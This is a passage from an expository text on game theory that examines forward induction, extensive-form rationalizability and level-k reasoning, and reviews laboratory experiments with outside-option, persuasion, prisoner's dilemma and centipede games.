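In the guessing game, the assumption is fairly mild. If Cora writes X to look irrational and Dan suspects a trick, he guesses X and the trick fails. The trick works only if he thinks she is at least as likely to have written Y, the letter that can only lose her money, as X. Cora would try it only if she thinks there is at least an even chance that he will guess Y.

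The assumption is far more demanding in the four-move centipede game, where Ann takes 1 at move 1 because Bob would otherwise take 3 at move 2 and leave her with 0. If Bob thinks there is at least a one-in-three chance that she will continue again, waiting until move 4 gives him an average of at least 3, since he gets 5 if she continues and 2 if she stops. If Ann in turn thinks there is at least a one-in-three chance that he will wait, she does well to continue and, if he waits, stop at move 3 for a payoff of 3.

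So a little doubt about how Bob would interpret one odd move is enough to overturn the solution. At move 2, Bob can't tell whether Ann is bluffing or confused, and he would like to wait if she is confused. Battigalli and Siniscalchi, who work through a centipede game of the same length, acknowledge that the best-rationalization principle relies on rather strong assumptions about how players revise their beliefs.

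The same difficulty affects the theory of reputation. In Selten's chain-store game, extensive-form rationalizability rules out an incumbent fighting early entrants to deter later ones, though this seems a natural thing to do. Battigalli counts this among the concept's unintuitive predictions, along with the lack of cooperation in the repeated prisoner's dilemma.

A defender of the concept can reply that a bluffer needs some kind of player to imitate, so if some people enjoy fighting or care about cooperation, the game should include them. Battigalli and Siniscalchi's theorem covers games in which players do not know each other's payoffs, so a surprising move can reveal that an opponent has unusual preferences. But in describing the game, the analyst must then decide which unusual preferences are possible. The reply also does not help with an opponent who has ordinary preferences but is confused.

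### Surprises as mistakes

One can also treat a surprising move as a slip. On that reading, Cora meant to stop but wrote the wrong letter by mistake, so the letter is not evidence of what she wanted. This view is compatible with backward-induction reasoning.

A theory of slips also needs an assumption about which slips are likely. Myerson's proper equilibrium assumes that mistakes are much rarer when they lower a player's payoff more, and it can support the opposite inference from extensive-form rationalizability. Battigalli's 1996 paper shows this for the burning-money game. Suppose player 1 expects player 2 to reply with R whether or not the unit burns, and so plans to keep it and choose D for a payoff of 1. Against those replies, "burn, D" gives player 1 a payoff of 0 and "burn, U" gives −1, so "burn, D" is the less harmful mistake. Player 2 therefore expects D after seeing the unit burn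 and replies with R, as player 1 expected. This is a proper equilibrium, although extensive-form rationalizability excludes both players' strategies.

The two theories use the same payoffs but differ in the belief that player 2 attributes to player 1. In the equilibrium, player 2 assumes that player 1 had the expected belief and acted irrationally given it, whereas under the best-rationalization principle, player 2 assumes that player 1 acted rationally on some other belief. Since "burn, D" is not a best reply to any belief, player 2 then infers that player 1 is playing "burn, U".

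The principle seems more convincing when the surprising move is deliberate and expensive, such as burning money, which people rarely do by accident. It is less convincing when the move is easy to make by mistake, or when the only belief that would justify it is absurd. In Reny's game, a slip or inattention is about as plausible an explanation as the hope that player 2 would give up a payoff of 2 at the last move. The principle still gives a slip or inattention no weight, because it ranks any belief that would justify the move, however unlikely, above a mistake.

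Some theories explain a deviation by supposing that the deviator believed in the wrong equilibrium, and Battigalli asks why the deviator should be wrong and not the observer. The same question applies to his own theory. Dan concludes from the written letter that Cora has misjudged him, and never considers that he may have misjudged how people like Cora reason.

### Surprises that spread from one opponent to another

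With more than two players, a surprise about one opponent can also change what a player believes about the others. Battigalli's 1996 paper gives an example of how odd the results can be. Nat chooses X or Y and doesn't care which. Ben bets on her choice and can later pay a small fine to switch his bet. Abi guesses each of Ben's two bets, winning a dollar for each correct guess and losing a dollar for each wrong one. After the first stage, Ben and Abi see each other's moves, but neither learns anything about Nat.

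Abi should be able to avoid a loss by copying Ben's first bet when she guesses the second one. Ben has learned nothing about Nat, so he has no reason to pay the fine and switch. But neither Pearce's version of extensive-form rationalizability nor the version with correlated beliefs guarantees this. If Abi's first guess surprises Ben, he may form a completely new belief about everyone, including Nat, and change his bet. Every path of the game is then possible.

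Battigalli's remedy is a version of the concept in which evidence about one opponent does not change a player's beliefs about the others. Catonini makes a milder change, in which players keep each order of belief in an opponent's rationality for as long as that opponent's own moves are consistent with it, whatever anyone else has done. This change doesn't alter the predicted paths of extensive-form rationalizability, because it matters only at information sets that the surviving strategies of some opponent no longer reach. It does matter for agreements among several people, where one person's deviation should not excuse the others from carrying out their threats.

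### How carefully players must revise their beliefs

How a player's beliefs at different information sets fit together matters much less, since all three updating rules leave the same strategies after every round. Battigalli and colleagues interpret the rules as degrees of introspection. Under the loosest rule, players need not consider in advance what they would believe at points they think impossible. If Isa is certain that Joe will quit, she can choose her first move without knowing how she would react if he continued. Under the stricter rules, she foresees her reactions everywhere and keeps them consistent.

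Since the solution is the same, extensive-form rationalizability does not require players to foresee their own reactions to surprises, but it does require them to foresee their opponents' reactions. Joe has to predict what Isa would do if he continued, even if she has never thought about it.

Battigalli and colleagues expect the same result for initial and backwards rationalizability, but warn that it may fail when the context restricts the players' beliefs. In their game between Isa and Joe, for example, suppose everyone takes it as understood that Isa is certain Joe will quit, and that if he continued, she would give *r* a probability of at least 3/5 after going Left and *l* a probability of at least 1/2 after going Right. The stricter rules require her to have the same belief in both cases. No belief can then meet the restriction, so none of her strategies survives round one. The loosest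 rule allows the two beliefs to differ, and her plan to go Right and then stop survives that round.

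## What experiments show about forward induction and depth of reasoning

Most laboratory tests of forward induction use the battle of the sexes with an outside option, because each round of elimination in that game yields a prediction that experimenters can test by counting players' choices. If people reason as forward induction assumes, player 1 turns down the outside option and both players choose the meeting player 1 prefers.

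### Three outside-option experiments

Cooper, DeJong, Forsythe and Ross (1993) had participants play 22 periods, alternating between the two roles and meeting anonymous partners from their own cohort. They reported only the last 11 periods, because choices in the first 11 differed significantly.

Balkenborg and Nagel (2016) ran 13 sessions with 154 students, who kept the same role for 50 rounds and were paired at random each round. In their version, a chance move first decides whether player 1 has an outside option. The outside option pays 7 to player 1, and the meeting player 1 likes less pays 6 to each player.

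Evdokimov and Rustichini (2016) ran an experiment with 230 participants. Both players got 7 if player 1 stayed out. If player 1 went in, coordinating on one option gave player 1 10 and player 2 5, coordinating on the other reversed these payoffs, and failing to coordinate gave both players nothing. Between rounds, player 1 learned nothing about player 2's choices, and player 2 learned only whether player 1 had gone in.

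Burkhard Schipper and Hang Zhou reanalysed all three experiments in *Level-k Thinking in the Extensive Form*. Their figures imply these shares of choices:

| Experiment | Stayed out | Went in for the preferred meeting | Went in for the other meeting | Player 2 chose player 1's preferred meeting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooper and colleagues | 20% | 78% | 2% | 92% |
| Balkenborg and Nagel | 88% | 2% | 10% | 57% |
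| Evdokimov and Rustichini | 62% | 36% | 2% | 78% |

Player 2's forward-induction inference was correct in two of the experiments, where nearly everyone who went in chose the preferred meeting (78 out of every 80 in the first experiment and 36 out of every 38 in the third). In Balkenborg and Nagel's experiment, about four in five of those who went in chose the other meeting, perhaps because its equal payoffs made it an obvious place to meet. Player 2 would usually have been wrong there to infer, from player 1 giving up 7, that player 1 had chosen the preferred meeting.

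The 92 per cent in the first experiment is weaker evidence than it looks, because participants had played both roles several times by period 12. A player 2 who had noticed what entrants do would make the same choice without reasoning about the outside option. Participants in Evdokimov and Rustichini's experiment received limited feedback, which makes this explanation much less likely there. The 78 per cent in that experiment is therefore the best evidence of the three that player 2 reasons forward.

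Player 1 less often takes the next step of relying on player 2's inference. In the third experiment, most stayed out and earned 7, although going in for the preferred meeting would have earned 7.8 on average against the replies participants actually gave. The mistake was small, since going in is worthwhile only if player 2 makes the right inference at least 70 per cent of the time, and someone who dislikes risk would want better odds.

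### Strong level-k thinking

Experimenters often explain such choices with level-k models, which start from a fixed belief, called the anchor, that usually makes all the opponent's strategies equally likely. A level-1 player plays a best reply to the anchor, a level-2 player plays a best reply to level 1, and so on. Schipper and Zhou adapt this to game trees, where a move can reveal that an opponent is not on the expected level. In their strong level-k model, a level-k player believes at each information set that the opponent is on the highest level below *k* that could have led there. If no such level could have, the player falls back on the anchor.

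Strong level-k reasoning resembles *k* rounds of extensive-form rationalizability, since both attribute to the opponent the most sophisticated reasoning that fits the moves so far. But strong level-k allows only the anchor as a belief in round one, whereas extensive-form rationalizability allows any belief.

The difference matters in the game where Ann gets 3 by staying out and 4 or 2 by meeting Bob. At level 1, Ann thinks L and R are equally likely, so she expects 2 on average from going in and choosing U, and she stays out. Bob thinks U and D are equally likely and chooses R. At level 2, Bob cannot explain Ann's entry by level-1 reasoning, so he returns to the anchor and still chooses R. Ann stays out at every level, whereas extensive-form rationalizability predicts that she goes in and Bob chooses L.

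Strong level-k is also sensitive to small changes in payoffs. In one of Schipper and Zhou's games, going in is worth 2.5 to player 1 under the anchor. If staying out pays 3, player 1 stays out at every level. If it pays 2, player 1 goes in from level 3 onwards and both players choose player 1's preferred meeting. Extensive-form rationalizability predicts this second outcome in both cases. The sensitivity is a problem for experiments, because the experimenter controls the money but not how much participants value it. The predictions of strong level-k also need not converge. When staying out pays too little to matter, they can cycle between the two meetings as the level rises, while the sets in extensive-form rationalizability can only shrink.

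The following table gives the share of choices that fit each model at level 3 or after three rounds:

| Experiment | Player 1: strong level-k | Player 1: three rounds | Player 2: strong level-k | Player 2: three rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooper and colleagues | 78% | 78% | 92% | 92% |
| Balkenborg and Nagel | 88% | 2% | 43% | 57% |
| Evdokimov and Rustichini | 62% | 36% | 22% | 78% |

Where the models disagree, strong level-k fits player 1 better, by 86 and 26 percentage points, and extensive-form rationalizability fits player 2 better, by 14 and 56 points. Schipper and Zhou suggest that treating all strategies as equally likely is natural for player 1, who knows nothing about the opponent, but not for player 2, who has just seen the opponent move. Their explanation is plausible, but the results would be much the same if player 1 disliked risk or doubted player 2's reasoning.

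The models agree on the experiment by Cooper and colleagues, so Schipper and Zhou use it for a different comparison. Under the ordinary level-k model, which ignores the game tree, a level-3 player 2 expects player 1 to stay out and is therefore indifferent between the replies. That model fits all of player 2's choices, but only because it rules none of them out. Strong level-k fits 92 per cent, and Schipper and Zhou conclude that the remaining 8 per cent of player 2s did not reason by forward induction.

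### A test with perfect information

Earlier experiments on forward induction, including Huck and Müller's 2005 study of burning money, mostly combined an outside option with hidden moves. Ghosh and colleagues wanted a simpler design, so they used games of perfect information. After 14 practice games, 50 students at the University of Groningen each played 48 games against a computer. On the screen, a marble fell through trapdoors that the two sides controlled in turn, and each side's goal was to land it in a bin with many marbles of its own colour. The 48 games were eight rounds of the same six games, redrawn so that they looked new.

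The instructions told participants that the computer always played a best reply to some plan it thought they had, and that it did not learn from earlier games. The experimenters programmed it to deviate often from its backward-induction move. Participants therefore had good reason to look for a purpose behind a surprising first move.

In one experimental version of Reny's game, the computer moves first and can stop for a payoff of 3. If both it and the participant continue, the computer can stop for 2 or continue again, which gives it 4 if the participant blunders at the last move. Under extensive-form rationalizability, the participant should continue in this game but stop in a second game, where the payoffs of 3 and 2 are swapped. Of the 50 participants, 42 continued at least as often in the first game as in the second.

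That probably isn't forward induction, although it looks like it. Ghosh and colleagues also tested a shortened game without the computer's opening move. In that game the computer had not given up anything, so the participant should stop. Only six participants continued more often in the full game than in the shortened one, two of them much more often, while 24 continued more often in the shortened game. In a similar pair of games with payoff ties, 12 participants leaned towards the forward-induction pattern and 17 leaned the other way.

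Participants seem to have looked at what the computer could still win and ignored what it had given up. A computer choosing between a sure 2 and a gamble on 4 might well gamble, while one that could have a sure 3 would probably take it. Several participants gave this explanation at the end, and one calculated that the average of 4 and 1 is 2.5, which is more than 2. But another described something like forward induction. This participant noticed that the computer was not assuming sensible play, took a risk and won a lot more.

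The evidence comes from one group of students who earned four cents a marble, but the instructions made the inference about as easy as possible. The result suggests that people do not readily see a forgone payoff as a clue, at least when other considerations point to the same choice.

### Counting rounds in a persuasion game

The outside-option game needs only three rounds, so we learn little from it about how far people can reason. Li and Schipper (2020), in *Strategic Reasoning in Persuasion Games*, used a game in which the experimenter can vary the number of rounds. A seller knows the quality of a good, from 1 to 4, and sends the buyer a list of possible qualities that must include the true one. The buyer then orders between one and four units. The seller earns 4 for each unit, and the buyer does best by ordering a number of units equal to the quality.

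Under prudent rationalizability, cautious sellers end up disclosing their quality. A seller with quality 4 proves it after two rounds of elimination. The buyer's response to an exact message settles after one round, to a list of two qualities after three, to a list of three after five, and to a list of four after seven. With only two possible qualities, three rounds solve the whole game.

In the spring of 2016, 372 participants at the University of California, Davis, played 30 rounds each. They changed partners within groups of six and were randomly assigned a role in each round. Half played with four qualities throughout, and the other half switched from two qualities to four after 15 rounds.

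Li and Schipper count information as unravelling when the lowest quality on the seller's list is the true one and the buyer orders accordingly. In the group that had four qualities throughout, this happened in 76 per cent of games, whereas it would have happened in 12 per cent if players had chosen at random. In the other group, it happened in 73 per cent of games with two qualities and 69 per cent after the switch to four.

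Participants' choices partly fit the number of rounds of reasoning required. The share of sellers who sent the predicted message rose with quality, from 35 to 88 per cent, and low qualities need the most rounds. Buyers' choices matched the prediction between 59 and 99 per cent of the time, less often when the list was longer. But over the first 15 rounds of play, the two-quality game did not unravel significantly more often than the four-quality game. If participants reasoned one round at a time, going from three rounds of reasoning to seven should have made more difference.

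A buyer who distrusts vague sellers and always assumes the worst quality on the list makes every choice that seven rounds of reasoning predict, without having to go through those rounds. Li and Schipper conclude that participants reasoned at relatively high levels, but they assign each one the highest level that fits their choice. A seller who proves the top quality therefore counts as having reasoned much further than the two rounds this takes. Li and Schipper also found higher levels among participants who did better on a test of abstract reasoning with visual patterns, though the effect was small.

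### What a choice reveals

All these interpretations assume that a choice shows how far a player has reasoned. In *How Many Levels Do Players Reason?*, Brandenburger, Danieli and Friedenberg (2017) explain why this assumption works when everyone moves at once. A strategy survives *m* rounds of elimination exactly when a rational player with *m* − 1 orders of belief in rationality could use it. If a participant's strategy survives round two but not round three, the participant has at most one order of belief in rationality.

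The same inference can be wrong in a game tree. A strategy that fails round *m* of extensive-form rationalizability may still be consistent with *m* − 1 orders of strong belief in rationality in some contexts. For example, Ann's staying out is consistent with them when everyone takes it for granted that Bob is tough.

In the published 2021 version of their paper, Brandenburger and colleagues work out which strategies are consistent with a given number of orders of reasoning in at least one context. They use an *m*-best response sequence, which starts with all the strategies of both players and then lists *m* further pairs of sets, each contained in the one before. Every strategy in a set must be a best reply to some conditional belief system under which the player strongly believes all the opponent's earlier sets, and the set must also contain every other best reply to that belief system.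 Extensive-form best response sets meet a similar requirement, but the belief concerns the opponent's final set, which suits players whose reasoning never stops.

In a large class of games, including all games of perfect information without relevant ties, a strategy belongs to the last set of some *m*-best response sequence exactly when a rational player with *m* − 1 orders of strong belief could use it in some context. The first *m* rounds of extensive-form rationalizability always form an *m*-best response sequence, but other sequences can end in entirely different strategies.

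This changes how to interpret the outside-option experiments. In those games, the only choice that no context can explain is going in for the less preferred meeting, so the 62 and 88 per cent who stayed out may have reasoned without limit. In Evdokimov and Rustichini's experiment, however, 36 per cent of player 1's choices were to go in for the preferred meeting, and 22 per cent of player 2's choices were the reply that prevents that meeting. No single context allows both, so either the participants did not all take the same things for granted, or some of them reasoned less far.

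#### The repeated prisoner's dilemma

Suppose Ann and Bob play the prisoner's dilemma three times. Each gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 4 and the other gets 0. Extensive-form rationalizability removes cooperation in period two in its second round of elimination. An experimenter who sees Ann cooperate in period two might conclude that she is irrational or does not strongly believe that Bob is rational.

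But suppose everyone assumes that each player starts out certain that the other will always defect. Every rational player then opens with defection. If Bob opens with cooperation, Ann cannot explain it as rational, and she may believe that he will cooperate in the last period if she cooperates now. Cooperating would then give her payoffs of 3 and then 4 in the remaining periods, while defecting would give her 4 and then 1. Her cooperation is therefore consistent with every order of strong belief in rationality.

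By contrast, Ann cannot justify a plan to cooperate in period two whatever Bob did in period one. At least one of Bob's two opening moves is consistent with his being rational, and after that move Ann must expect him to defect in the last period, so she gains nothing by cooperating. Experimenters can observe such a plan only with the strategy method, which asks participants in advance what they would do in each situation. Watching a single game reveals only one of Ann's two replies, and either reply can be justified on its own.

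Cooperation in period one is easier to interpret. It fits one order of strong belief in rationality but not two, in any context.

#### The centipede game

Experiments with long centipede games usually find that people continue for several moves before they stop. Ghosh and colleagues mention two explanations from that literature. Players may expect some opponents to be altruistic, or they may doubt that the opponent's real payoffs are the ones the experimenter set. A third explanation is that people reason only a few steps ahead, and that those who continue longest reason the fewest steps ahead.

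Brandenburger and colleagues show that this third reading is valid for the player who moves first but not for the other player. In the four-move game, suppose everyone takes it for granted that Ann expects Bob to stop at move 2. A rational Ann then stops at move 1. If she continues, Bob cannot explain this as rational, so he may expect her to continue again, in which case he waits for the 5 he can get at move 4. Waiting is therefore consistent with every order of strong belief in rationality. The only plan that shows Bob is irrational is never stopping, because continuing at the last move is a mistake whatever he believes.

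Surprise cannot explain why Ann would continue at her first move, because she has not yet observed anything. With unlimited reasoning, she stops there. To see why, consider the strategies that both players can use in a context with every order of strong belief, and choose a pair that keeps the game going longest. If Ann continues at her first move, then whoever continues last must be certain that the other will stop at the next move, and would do better to stop first. Ann therefore never continues in such a context. With fewer orders she can continue, and the later she plans to stop, the fewer orders her plan is consistent with. In the four-move game, a plan to stop at move 3 is consistent with two orders but not three, and a plan never to stop is consistent with her own rationality but with no order of strong belief.

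An experimenter who wants to measure depth of reasoning with centipede games should look at first movers, because second movers who continue look just as naive but provide no evidence about how deeply they reason.

### Recent work on bounded reasoning

Level-k models face a similar problem even in simultaneous-move games. Liu and Ziegler (2025), in *Reasoning about Bounded Reasoning*, study two-player games of this kind and argue that a fitted level can reflect a participant's opinion of others just as well as a limit on the participant's own thinking, because someone who could reason ten steps will stop at two if the opponent seems to stop at one. Liu and Ziegler also show that if an analyst assumes only the idea common to all level-k models and leaves the anchor open, the predictions for every level, taken over all anchors, include every action that is a best reply to some belief. They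 call this essentially an impossibility result for an experimenter who observes only choices.

One solution is to collect other data besides choices. In *Identifying level-k reasoning in repeated games*, Gill and Rosokha (2026) model both the strategies people choose for a whole repeated game and their beliefs about others' strategies. When they apply levels to these whole-game strategies, they find that participants with greater cognitive ability and more experience reason at higher levels.

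*Revisiting the Intra-Team Communication Method to Elicit Level-k Reasoning in Beauty Contests* (2026) uses messages in which players explain their choices. Raters record the lowest level of reasoning that a message clearly shows and the highest level it could reflect. Someone who proposes 20 "because it's the biggest number" counts as level 0, since the message contains no response to what others might do.

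Neither paper tests extensive-form rationalizability, but written reasons would be the most useful addition to the outside-option experiments. When player 2 chooses the forward-induction reply, the choice alone doesn't show whether they worked out why player 1 gave up 7 or merely guessed that player 1 is greedy.
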